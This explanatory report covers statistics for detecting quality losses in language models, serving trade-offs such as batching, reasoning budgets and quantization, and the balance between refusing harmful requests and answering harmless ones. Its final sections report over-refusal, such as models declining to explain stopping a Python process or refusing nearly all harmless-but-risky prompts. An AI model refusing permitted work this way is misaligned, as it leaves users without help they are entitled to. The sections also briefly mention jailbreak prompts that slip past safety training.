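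Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing cut the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of taking the number per version from a calculator for unpaired tests and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two versions' scores. With three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala tried, the shortcut gives only about half the questions needed.

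Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a loss. With 690 questions, the evaluator should expect about 38 answers to get worse and 17 to get better. If the versions were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this test on about 25,000 questions and detected a loss of only 0.79 points in a compressed language model.

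The number of disagreements alone doesn't measure harm. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning the same model, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed whether it got the answer right on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. Two compressed versions each changed the result on about 9% of questions, but only one showed a loss of accuracy.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times the naive one. Such a test would need about nine times as many questions as the formula suggests. Such underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

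If new questions are scarce, asking each one several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition helps less and less because it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

Many tests are too small to detect the losses they are supposed to rule out. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) tested four language models on four benchmarks of 500 questions each, before and after compression. The smallest reliably detectable loss was between 2.8 and 4.0 points, depending on how often the original and compressed versions disagreed. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the observed change was smaller than that.

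A result of "no significant loss" from such a test is weak evidence that quality was preserved. Kaplan instead chose a tolerance of 0.3 rating points in advance and accepted a version as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in ratings lay within that tolerance. A version that stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 passed. Storing them in 3 bits lowered the rating by 0.70 points on average, but by only 0.09 on simple arithmetic and by 1.11 on harder problems, so a test made up mostly of simple arithmetic could have missed the loss.

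Splitting a loss into its causes takes more data than detecting it. The employer needs about 470 rechecked files per system to detect the total fall of 7.8 points, but about 7,300 to confirm that the software contributed 2.1 of those points. At 40 files a day, that is roughly nine months of work on each system. The work would take less time if two similar reviewers handled the same files, so that the employer could pair the results.

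### When the judge makes mistakes

Experts can rarely check thousands of cases. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites machine translation research in which detecting small differences would have required an unrealistically large budget. Developers therefore often use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes can hide a loss in the unmeasured quantity.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship between the true share of correct answers, θ, and the share the judge passes:

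share passed = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose these are 90% and 70%. A fall in true accuracy from 80% to 77% is then measured as a fall from 78.0% to 76.2%. Detecting this 1.8-point drop instead of the full three points would take about 8,550 questions per version rather than 2,900, if each version is tested on a separate set.

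The problem is worse if the judge treats the two versions differently. Suppose the new version's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge passes 40% of them instead of 30%. It then passes 78.5% of the new version's answers, so a real loss of three points looks like a gain of half a point. More questions wouldn't help, because they would only make the wrong result more precise. Crayton expresses the distortion as the difference between the judge's net errors on the two versions, where

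net error = (share of wrong answers passed) × (1 − θ) − (share of correct answers rejected) × θ

In the example, the net error is −2.0 points for the old version and +1.5 for the new one, which accounts for the 3.5-point distortion.

In Crayton's study of invented facts, the automatic scorer agreed with a separate AI rater on 92% of answers in a balanced sample. But on another set of answers, the two gave different estimates of how much a prompt changed the model's behavior. By the scorer's labels, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge made it invent facts 9.3 percentage points more often than a neutral request to reconsider did. By the rater's labels for the same answers, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The rater was also a language model, so its figure may be wrong.

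Evaluators can solve Lee and colleagues' equation for θ after estimating q₁ and q₀ from human-labeled answers. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is then close to zero. The correction can also be imprecise. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labeled answers were needed for a confidence interval ten points wide, which is far too wide to detect a three-point loss. When Crayton corrected another comparison, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. To detect a small loss, it is usually better to have people label both versions' answers to the same questions and compare those labels directly.

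Adding AI judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes, since agreement among the judges can't reveal them.

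## Serving language models: speed and cost against answer quality

Companies that serve language models compete on price and speed. They can improve both by running the same model more efficiently. They can also shorten its reasoning, send requests to a smaller model or store its weights at lower precision, but these changes can make the answers worse, which most customers can't easily check.

### Many requests in one batch

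A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As Ramani and Tantawi (2026) describe in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, a server first processes the whole prompt, usually in one pass, and then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must load the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory. Loading them takes as long for one user as for a hundred, so servers process many requests together in a *batch*. Requests can join or leave the batch after every step.

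Users notice two delays. The *time to first token* is the time between sending the request and the start of the answer, including any wait for a place in the batch. The *time between tokens* determines how fast the rest of the answer appears. Operators also care about *throughput*, the number of tokens per second the machine generates for all users combined, because the machine costs the same per hour however many tokens it produces.

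In Ramani and Tantawi's model, each step takes a fixed time plus a small amount for every request in the batch. They fitted the model to measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on an Nvidia H100 chip. For prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 512, their figures give a step time of about 6.68 + 0.13X milliseconds, where X is the number of requests:

| Requests in the batch | Time between tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
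|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 ms | 147 | 147 |
| 16 | 8.8 ms | 114 | 1,820 |
| 64 | 15.1 ms | 66 | 4,250 |
| 256 | 40.2 ms | 25 | 6,370 |

Going from 1 request to 16 slows each user by 22% and multiplies throughput by 12. Going from 64 to 256 slows each user by 63% and adds only 50% to throughput. (The last row is the least certain, because the researchers tested the model only at light to moderate load.)

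Customers can see both sides of the trade-off between speed and cost. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, give the example of Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which offered the same model at about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. They explain that this needs no new hardware, only a different balance between speed and cost.

Price per token and tokens per second do not depend on whether the answers are right. One test described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* makes servers keep generating to a set length, even where the model would have stopped. This makes speeds comparable but does not check the answers. SemiAnalysis now runs accuracy checks alongside its throughput tests.

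### A reasoning budget for each kind of question

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *reasoning budget* is the number of tokens a model may use for this. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, calculate how a server should set the budget for different kinds of questions when other users are waiting.

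Their server answers one question at a time, in order of arrival. With a budget of ℓ tokens, a question of type k takes

tₖ = t₀ₖ + cₖℓ

seconds, and the model answers it correctly with probability

pₖ = Aₖ(1 − exp(−bₖℓ)) + Dₖ

Dₖ is the accuracy without any reasoning, Aₖ is the most that reasoning can add, and bₖ determines how quickly the gain comes. Each token adds less than the one before. Questions arrive at random and different types take different times, so this is an M/G/1 queue, and the average wait follows from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula used earlier for the reviewer. The operator chooses the budgets that maximize

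J = α × average accuracy − average time in the system

The weight α sets the value of accuracy relative to time. At α = 30, the operator would give up 3.3 percentage points of average accuracy to save one second. Ozbas and Bastopcu prove that J has a single maximum as long as the queue is stable.

They measured accuracy and time for Qwen3-8B, another small open model, on six public datasets: competition mathematics (AIME), school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), predicting what a program does (CRUXEval), mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) and school science (ARC-Challenge). One question arrived every ten seconds on average (a rate of 0.1), and all six types were equally common. The maximum budget was 32,768 tokens. Their fitted curves give these accuracies:

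| Dataset | Best budget, in tokens | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy at the best budget | Accuracy at the maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 340 | 28% | 76% | 100% |
| BBH | 345 | 15% | 47% | 86% |
| ARC-Challenge | 30 | 49% | 88% | 88% |
| GPQA | 0 | 28% | 28% | 63% |
| CRUXEval | 0 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| AIME | 0 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Average | – | 20% | 40% | 75% |

At the optimum, the server gets every AIME and CRUXEval question wrong, and these make up a third of its traffic. An operator who switched to the optimal budgets from a flat 100 tokens per question would still see average accuracy rise from 32% to 40%, even though only GSM8K and BBH had improved.

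AIME gets no budget because its first reasoning token adds only 0.011 percentage points of accuracy and takes 0.012 seconds, which the operator values at 0.04 points. Later tokens add even less, so they aren't worth the time either. On GSM8K, by contrast, the first token adds 0.23 points.

Long answers also delay other questions. If the operator gave AIME questions 2,000 tokens each and left the other budgets unchanged, AIME accuracy would rise to about 19%, but each AIME question would occupy the server for 24 seconds. The average time in the system for all questions would rise from 2.2 seconds to 18. At the maximum budget, the AIME questions alone would keep more than six such servers busy, so this server could not have reached 68% accuracy on them.

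The single queue exaggerates this effect. On a server that batches requests, a long answer slows the others slightly instead of blocking them. But even if nobody were waiting, AIME would get no budget unless α exceeded about 111. AIME gets zero mainly because the objective gives everyone's time the same weight. Someone with a competition problem would probably wait several minutes for a correct solution, while someone with a school science question might not.

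### How many machines to run

An operator can also pay for more copies of the model, called replicas, instead of cutting the reasoning budget. Ramani and Tantawi built a controller that uses their queueing model to choose the number of replicas. About every 42 seconds, it predicts both delays for different numbers of replicas and picks the cheapest option that meets the targets. They compared it with a controller that has no delay targets, which estimates how many tokens per second each replica can generate and runs enough replicas to match demand. They tested both on Llama-3.1-8B while traffic rose to four times its initial level and fell again over 44 minutes.

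The queueing controller missed a latency target in 7 of 127 control cycles, compared with 27 of 128 for the throughput controller. These totals combine two tests with different results, although the throughput controller used fewer replicas in both.

In the test with long prompts, the throughput controller used 4% fewer replicas on average than the queueing controller. Its median time to first token was 44.5 milliseconds, almost the same as the queueing controller's 43.8. But at one point 194 requests were waiting, and in its worst cycle the average time to first token reached 7.8 seconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for the queueing controller. It also ran five replicas at its peak, while the queueing controller never ran more than three. The long delays probably occurred because it added replicas too late. If so, adding them earlier could have reduced the delays without increasing the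 average number of replicas.

In the test with long answers, the throughput controller used 28% fewer replicas than the queueing controller but missed the target for time between tokens in 5 of 64 cycles, while the queueing controller never missed it. This looks more like a real tradeoff between replicas and speed. Even in its slowest cycle, the queueing controller averaged 9.5 milliseconds per token against a target of 13, so it may have used more replicas than it needed. Each controller ran only once per test, so the exact counts might not repeat.

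### Weaker answers at busy times

When no spare machines are available, an operator can save capacity by giving weaker answers. *TRIAGE* (2026) tests a system in which a small model handles every question and a larger one helps with some of them. A version that adjusted to load stopped using the larger model altogether at 2, 6 and 12 requests per second. Compared with a version that ignored load, it cut 95th-percentile latency by 85% to 96% and lowered answer quality by about 7 percentage points. The paper describes this as a trade along a frontier. The two versions behaved identically on an idle machine, so a quality test during a quiet hour would not have shown the loss.

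Keeping the longer reasoning can also fail users who need an answer by a deadline. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the share of answers produced with reasoning that were valid and arrived in time fell from about 79% with 8 simultaneous requests to 1.4% with 56. Answers without reasoning always arrived in time, although they slowed from 2.6 to 14 seconds.

A faster but weaker model can use more capacity than a strong one. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) models users who ask again when an answer is bad. In one illustrative example, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per request and always satisfies the user. A weaker model takes 60 milliseconds but fails 60% of the time, and 80% of the disappointed users try again. So 48% of the weaker model's requests lead to another, and each task takes 1/(1 − 0.48) = 1.92 attempts on average, or 115 milliseconds. An operator who reported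 the time per request would show a 40% saving while using 15% more capacity.

Switching to a weaker model during a surge can make the queue grow faster. Suppose 33,300 new requests arrive every second and the strong model can finish 30,000, so the queue grows by 3,300 a second. The operator switches everyone to the weaker model, which finishes 50,000 a second. But 24,000 of those requests come back each second, so the queue now grows by 7,300 a second.

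In this example, the switch saves capacity only if users retry fewer than 40% of requests. Real retry rates may be well below that, and the example assumes that users retry at once, when many would wait or give up. Sanabria proposes moving only the requests that the weaker model handles well. If these made up 30% of the traffic, moving them before the surge would keep the load within capacity.

### Three changes to Claude Code

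In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Anthropic made all three to save time or tokens, but only one was a deliberate trade-off.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Users saw a notice and could switch back, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 and called it "the wrong tradeoff". It had measured both quality and delay but misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed. The slight average loss may also have hidden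 larger losses on hard tasks, as in Ozbas and Bastopcu's model, but Anthropic doesn't break the results down by difficulty.

The second change, which took effect on March 26, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. The model no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the server from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Quality and cost both got worse, so this was not a trade-off, and the fix on April 10 could improve both. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test.

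The third was a trade-off that Anthropic didn't know about. Its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time to see its effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. A single bad result among many evaluations can be due to chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

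The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks, so anyone comparing user satisfaction before March with early April would have blamed the effort setting for the bug's effects too. Because all three changes affected the product, not the model, tests of the model through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, would not have revealed the problems. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

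### Fewer bits per weight

*Quantization* means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. The chip then has less data to load for each token, which makes the server faster and cheaper to run. Up to a point, this loses almost no accuracy. In more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama-3.1 models, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-bit floating-point format lost essentially no accuracy compared with the usual 16 bits, and well-tuned 8-bit integers lost 1% to 3%. Storing only the weights in 4 bits did about as well as the 8-bit methods.

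Stronger compression does more harm, especially to small models that reason at length. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, largely kept its accuracy at 4 bits. At 3 bits, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning length grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. A different 3-bit method avoided much of the loss in accuracy, with a score of 71.6%. A model with 14 billion weights lost only about 4 points on average under the more harmful method.

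The extra reasoning can cancel out the speedup. Loading 3 bits per weight instead of 16 can make generating each token at most 5.3 times faster. But the 1.5-billion-weight model used 4.5 times as many tokens per answer and got fewer answers right, so it needed 8.2 times as many tokens for each correct answer. Even with the full 5.3-fold speedup, a correct answer would take about 50% longer, although the server would generate many more tokens per second.

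In 52% of its errors, the compressed 3-bit model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 26% for the original model. When Lotfi and colleagues made words like "wait" and "but" less likely, average reasoning length fell by 12% to 23%, usually with no loss of accuracy.

*STEPQuant* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in a Kimi model whose running memory of the text was stored uniformly in 4 bits. The model wrote an average of about 63,000 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none. A throughput test that fixed the length of every answer would not detect this without a separate accuracy check.

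Tests with short answers can miss the damage from compressing a model. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), retraining heavily compressed models restored much of their performance on short questions but less on long derivations. The short tests only compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed answers, so the model didn't have to write anything.

### The same model from different providers

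Many companies sell access to the same open models. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested competing providers of six such models. Eleven providers of Llama-3.3-70B scored between 56% and 96% on GSM8K. The provider with the lowest score charged $1.27 per million tokens, while the cheapest charged $0.21 and scored 96%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores for the same model ranged only from 78% to 84%. With 150 questions per test, chance could explain a 6-point spread but not a 40-point spread. A customer who checked only MMLU would have had little reason to avoid the provider that scored 56% on arithmetic.

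Such large gaps were unusual. For the other five models, providers' GSM8K scores were within 9 points of each other. More expensive providers tended to be faster. The typical correlation with price was −0.61 for delay but only 0.05 for accuracy. Among providers with adequate accuracy, the cheapest typically had a 95th-percentile delay 7.8 times that of the fastest.

A provider that is both more expensive and less accurate than its competitors offers customers no trade-off. It may have set up the model badly, or it may be saving money without passing the savings on to customers. The software that runs the model can also have a large effect on accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a study by Pape and colleagues that changed only this software and kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same. Across five programs, one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied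 by 16.6 points. Some of the causes were default settings that an operator could correct without any trade-off. Others were small numerical errors from methods that high throughput requires, so they are part of a real trade-off.

These differences make it hard to measure the effect of precision by comparing providers. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 versions of the open model gpt-oss-120B. The six versions sold as 8-bit or "turbo" averaged 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME than the other 13. This seems to conflict with Kurtić and colleagues' finding that 8-bit floating point is nearly lossless, but the two studies used different models and tests. *Token Arena* also gives inconsistent figures for the largest gap on AIME, 9.5 and 12.5 points.

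Customers may not know which version of a model they are getting. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some of the site's providers may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it. *DiFR* (2025) proposes checking a provider's output against what a trusted copy of the model would generate. In a small trial, output from the provider Groq was consistent with its advertised precision. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because harmless differences, such as how the conversation is formatted, can also cause one.

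A single check also goes out of date. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest provider that met their standards for accuracy and availability had changed in 6 of 35 comparisons, although posted prices had barely moved. Only one of the six changes came from a fall in accuracy, and the rest came from changes in availability, request limits, and a provider leaving the market.

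## Refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This training can result in *harmful compliance*, which is fulfilling a request the model should have declined, or *over-refusal*, which is declining a harmless one. For example, Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model can avoid all harmful compliance by refusing everything, or all over-refusal by answering everything, so measuring only one of the two rates can hide failures of the other kind.

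### One threshold and two error rates

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, describes how the two rates are linked. Suppose a model gives every request a risk score and refuses those that score above a threshold, *t*. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the *separation*, *d*. Then

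over-refusal = 1 − Φ(t)

harmful compliance = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Moving the threshold gives these pairs:

| Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance, separation 2 | Harmful compliance, separation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
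| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Plotting the two rates against each other gives a curve, which is the frontier for a model with that separation. Changing the threshold moves the model along this frontier, and increasing the separation shifts the frontier.

At a separation of 2, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 cuts harmful compliance from 15.9% to 2.3% and raises over-refusal from 15.9% to 50%. If 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, the model refuses 136 more of them and about 341,000 more harmless ones, or 2,500 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The tradeoff would look much better on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where that ratio would be only about 2.5. With a separation of 3, the model could reach 2.3% harmful compliance while refusing only 15.9% of harmless requests.

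The exchange rate, in points of over-refusal per point of harmful compliance avoided, is exp(d²/2 − dt). At a separation d of 2, it is 1 when the threshold t is 1 and 7.4 when t is 0. Since there are 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, stopping one more harmful request means refusing about 1,000 more harmless ones when t is 1 and 7,400 when t is 0. Refusing that many may be worthwhile to block instructions for making a nerve agent, but hardly to block an insulting joke, so a developer has good reason to set different thresholds for different topics.

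### Two studies with different correlations

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit that measured both rates for 21 open-weight models. They collected more than 7 million answers to prompts from four public sets. Two of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The main comparison uses Llama's judgments on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound risky and a smaller set of harmful prompts.

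Over-refusal ranged from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.7% for Airavata-7B. Harmful compliance ranged from zero for five models to 29.7% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The correlation between the two rates was −0.032, practically zero. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are independent and don't trade off predictably.

If risk scores were normally distributed, as in the example, each pair of rates would be enough to calculate a model's threshold and separation:

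| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Implied threshold | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.7% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.30% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

On these figures, DeepSeek and Llama differ more in threshold than in separation. If Llama over-refused as rarely as DeepSeek, it would comply with about 12% of harmful requests, against DeepSeek's 30%. Qwen separates harmful from harmless requests better than Llama, so it does better on both rates. Airavata does badly on both because it separates them poorly. The estimates are rough, partly because the judges counted a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe even when the model hadn't refused.

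The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata. Among the other 20 models, the correlation is about −0.40, so those that over-refused more tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but 20 models are too few to rule out chance. Measurement error may also have weakened the correlation. Across models and test sets, the two judges' estimates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance was 0.11% by one judge's estimate and 1.12% by the other's.

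Two years earlier, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had found a very strong relationship. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. They concluded that most models simply accept over-refusal as the price of safety. (Their correlation is positive because they counted refusals of harmful prompts, while the audit counted unsafe answers to them.)

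The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Cui and colleagues included commercial models, some of them extremely cautious. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of their roughly 1,000 hardest safe prompts, while Mistral's large model refused 9.7%. Differences this large make a trade-off easy to see.

They had also chosen the hard prompts because at least three leading models refused them, which exaggerates over-refusal. Some of those prompts may really have been harmful. The automatic check meant to remove harmful prompts missed 16% of them in a comparison with expert labels, and missed prompts are probably more common among those that several models refused. A model good at refusing harmful requests would refuse these too, which would strengthen the correlation.

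### Why the correlation can't settle the question

Even a perfectly measured correlation across models wouldn't show what happens when a developer changes one model. Suppose model A has a separation of 2 and model B has a separation of 3, and each developer considers two thresholds:

| Model | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
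| B | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| B | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

If A runs at a threshold of 1 and B at 1.5, A refuses more harmless requests than B and also complies with more harmful ones. But raising A's threshold to 1.5 to match B's over-refusal rate would almost double A's harmful compliance, to 30.9%. Someone who compared the models only at their original thresholds would miss this tradeoff and could wrongly conclude that over-refusal does nothing for safety.

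A comparison of models will show a clear trade-off if they differ mainly in their thresholds, and the opposite if they differ mainly in separation, since models with better separation do better on both rates. If they differ in both, the correlation can be near zero even though every model faces a trade-off. The audit is therefore good evidence that models differ in how well they recognize harmful requests, and that a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe, but not that a developer can lower one model's refusal rate without making it answer more harmful requests. A strong correlation wouldn't prove the trade-off unavoidable either, because a developer might still be able to increase the separation.

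Testing for a trade-off within one model requires varying how cautious it is. Cui and colleagues did this on a small scale with four models by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that told them to be helpful and safe. All four refused more harmful prompts and more safe ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on safe ones. Its implied separation was about 1.4 both before and after, so the instructions seem to have made it more cautious but no better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones. The trade-off was better for Mistral's large model, whose refusals rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on safe ones.

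OpenAI's successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo moved the other way. The share of the hardest safe prompts they refused fell from 57.4% to 38.4% and then 12.7%, but they also answered more harmful prompts, and the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. The GPT-4 models that followed shifted the frontier, refusing about as few safe prompts as that version but far more harmful ones.

### Training without the apology

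Two studies from 2026 tried to produce such a shift through training. Developers often teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with answers that apologize and then explain the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the apology causes over-refusal. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In one version the safety answers contained both the apology and the explanation, and in another only the explanation.

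For Llama-3.1-8B, training without the phrase cut full or partial refusals of harmless but risky-sounding questions from 61% to 29% on one test set. The model trained with the phrase didn't properly explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained without it gave instructions for the balloon and still refused to explain how to blow up a house.

Harmful compliance stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. If the training had only raised the model's threshold for refusing, such a large drop in over-refusal would have increased harmful compliance to about 11%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the model better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The training probably did increase harmful compliance slightly, since a second model, Mistral-7B, complied with more harmful requests on both tests (1% to 4%, and 0% to 6%). But on four harder sets,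 which included prompts designed to trick models, neither model did worse on average.

Kim and Kim think models learn to connect a fixed opening phrase with words like "kill" or "shoot" instead of with the meaning of the request. In one experiment, they added the refusal phrase only to training answers for requests containing "shoot". Compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 88% to 90% when they added the phrase to answers for other keywords. Even starting every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" reduced compliance with harmless questions from 71% to 44%. The problem seems to come partly from using the same opening every time, whatever it says.

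### Deciding before reasoning

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PreSafe, a training method for models that refuse harmful requests less reliably when they reason at length before answering. PreSafe trains the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. A small classifier learns which requests to refuse from a safer model, such as the same model with its reasoning turned off. During training, an extra component tries to predict the classifier's decision from the main model's internal representation of the request before any reasoning starts, which pushes the model to encode the decision early. The developer then removes the extra component, so the finished model needs no more compute to run.

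Chen and colleagues compared PreSafe with R2D, an earlier method that trains models to consider safety while they reason. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the results were:

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% | 66.0% | 1.3 |
| R2D | 38.2% | 16.3% | 1.3 |
| PreSafe | 11.4% | 5.4% | 2.8 |

R2D made the model far more cautious without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A report that gave only the third column would make R2D look like a great success. PreSafe improved the tradeoff itself, although it still raised over-refusal for this model. At PreSafe's over-refusal rate of 11.4%, the original model would have failed to refuse about 45% of harmful requests.

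On Qwen3-4B, over-refusal fell from 16.8% to 10.4% and failures to refuse fell from 26.0% to 2.9%. Over-refusal rose in four of the six models tested and fell in two.

The harmless requests in this test were ordinary instructions. Refusing one in nine of them is a lot for a chatbot, and the rate could well be higher on harmless requests that sound risky. PreSafe models also failed to refuse 14% to 25% of a set of prompts written to get around safety training.

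### Requests that no model can separate

A researcher and an attacker sometimes send the same request, word for word. If the model has only the text, the separation for these requests is zero, so any threshold treats both people alike. Developers can instead have the model give a partial answer or use information about who is asking.

OpenAI adopted partial answers for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that its earlier model o3 learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. When they asked o3 how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, it gave full details for one wording and refused another that asked for the same information. The new training judges the answer instead. Each answer receives a reward of

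r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives.

Suppose a user asks about a dangerous virus. A full protocol scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The reward is the product of the two scores, so both answers earn 0.1. A general explanation without the laboratory details might score 0.6 and 0.95, which earns 0.57. Under the old training, the model could choose only between the full protocol and the refusal.

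Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of the training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. Among OpenAI's production models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about biological risks carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

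The study reports helpfulness scores, but its main results don't include an over-refusal rate. In the automatic grading, the largest helpfulness gain was on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal got the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice scored higher. Much of that gain may therefore reflect better refusals. The gains on benign and ambiguous prompts, where over-refusal matters, were small but statistically significant.

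The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) is designed to make refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses. If it works as intended, neither error rate changes.

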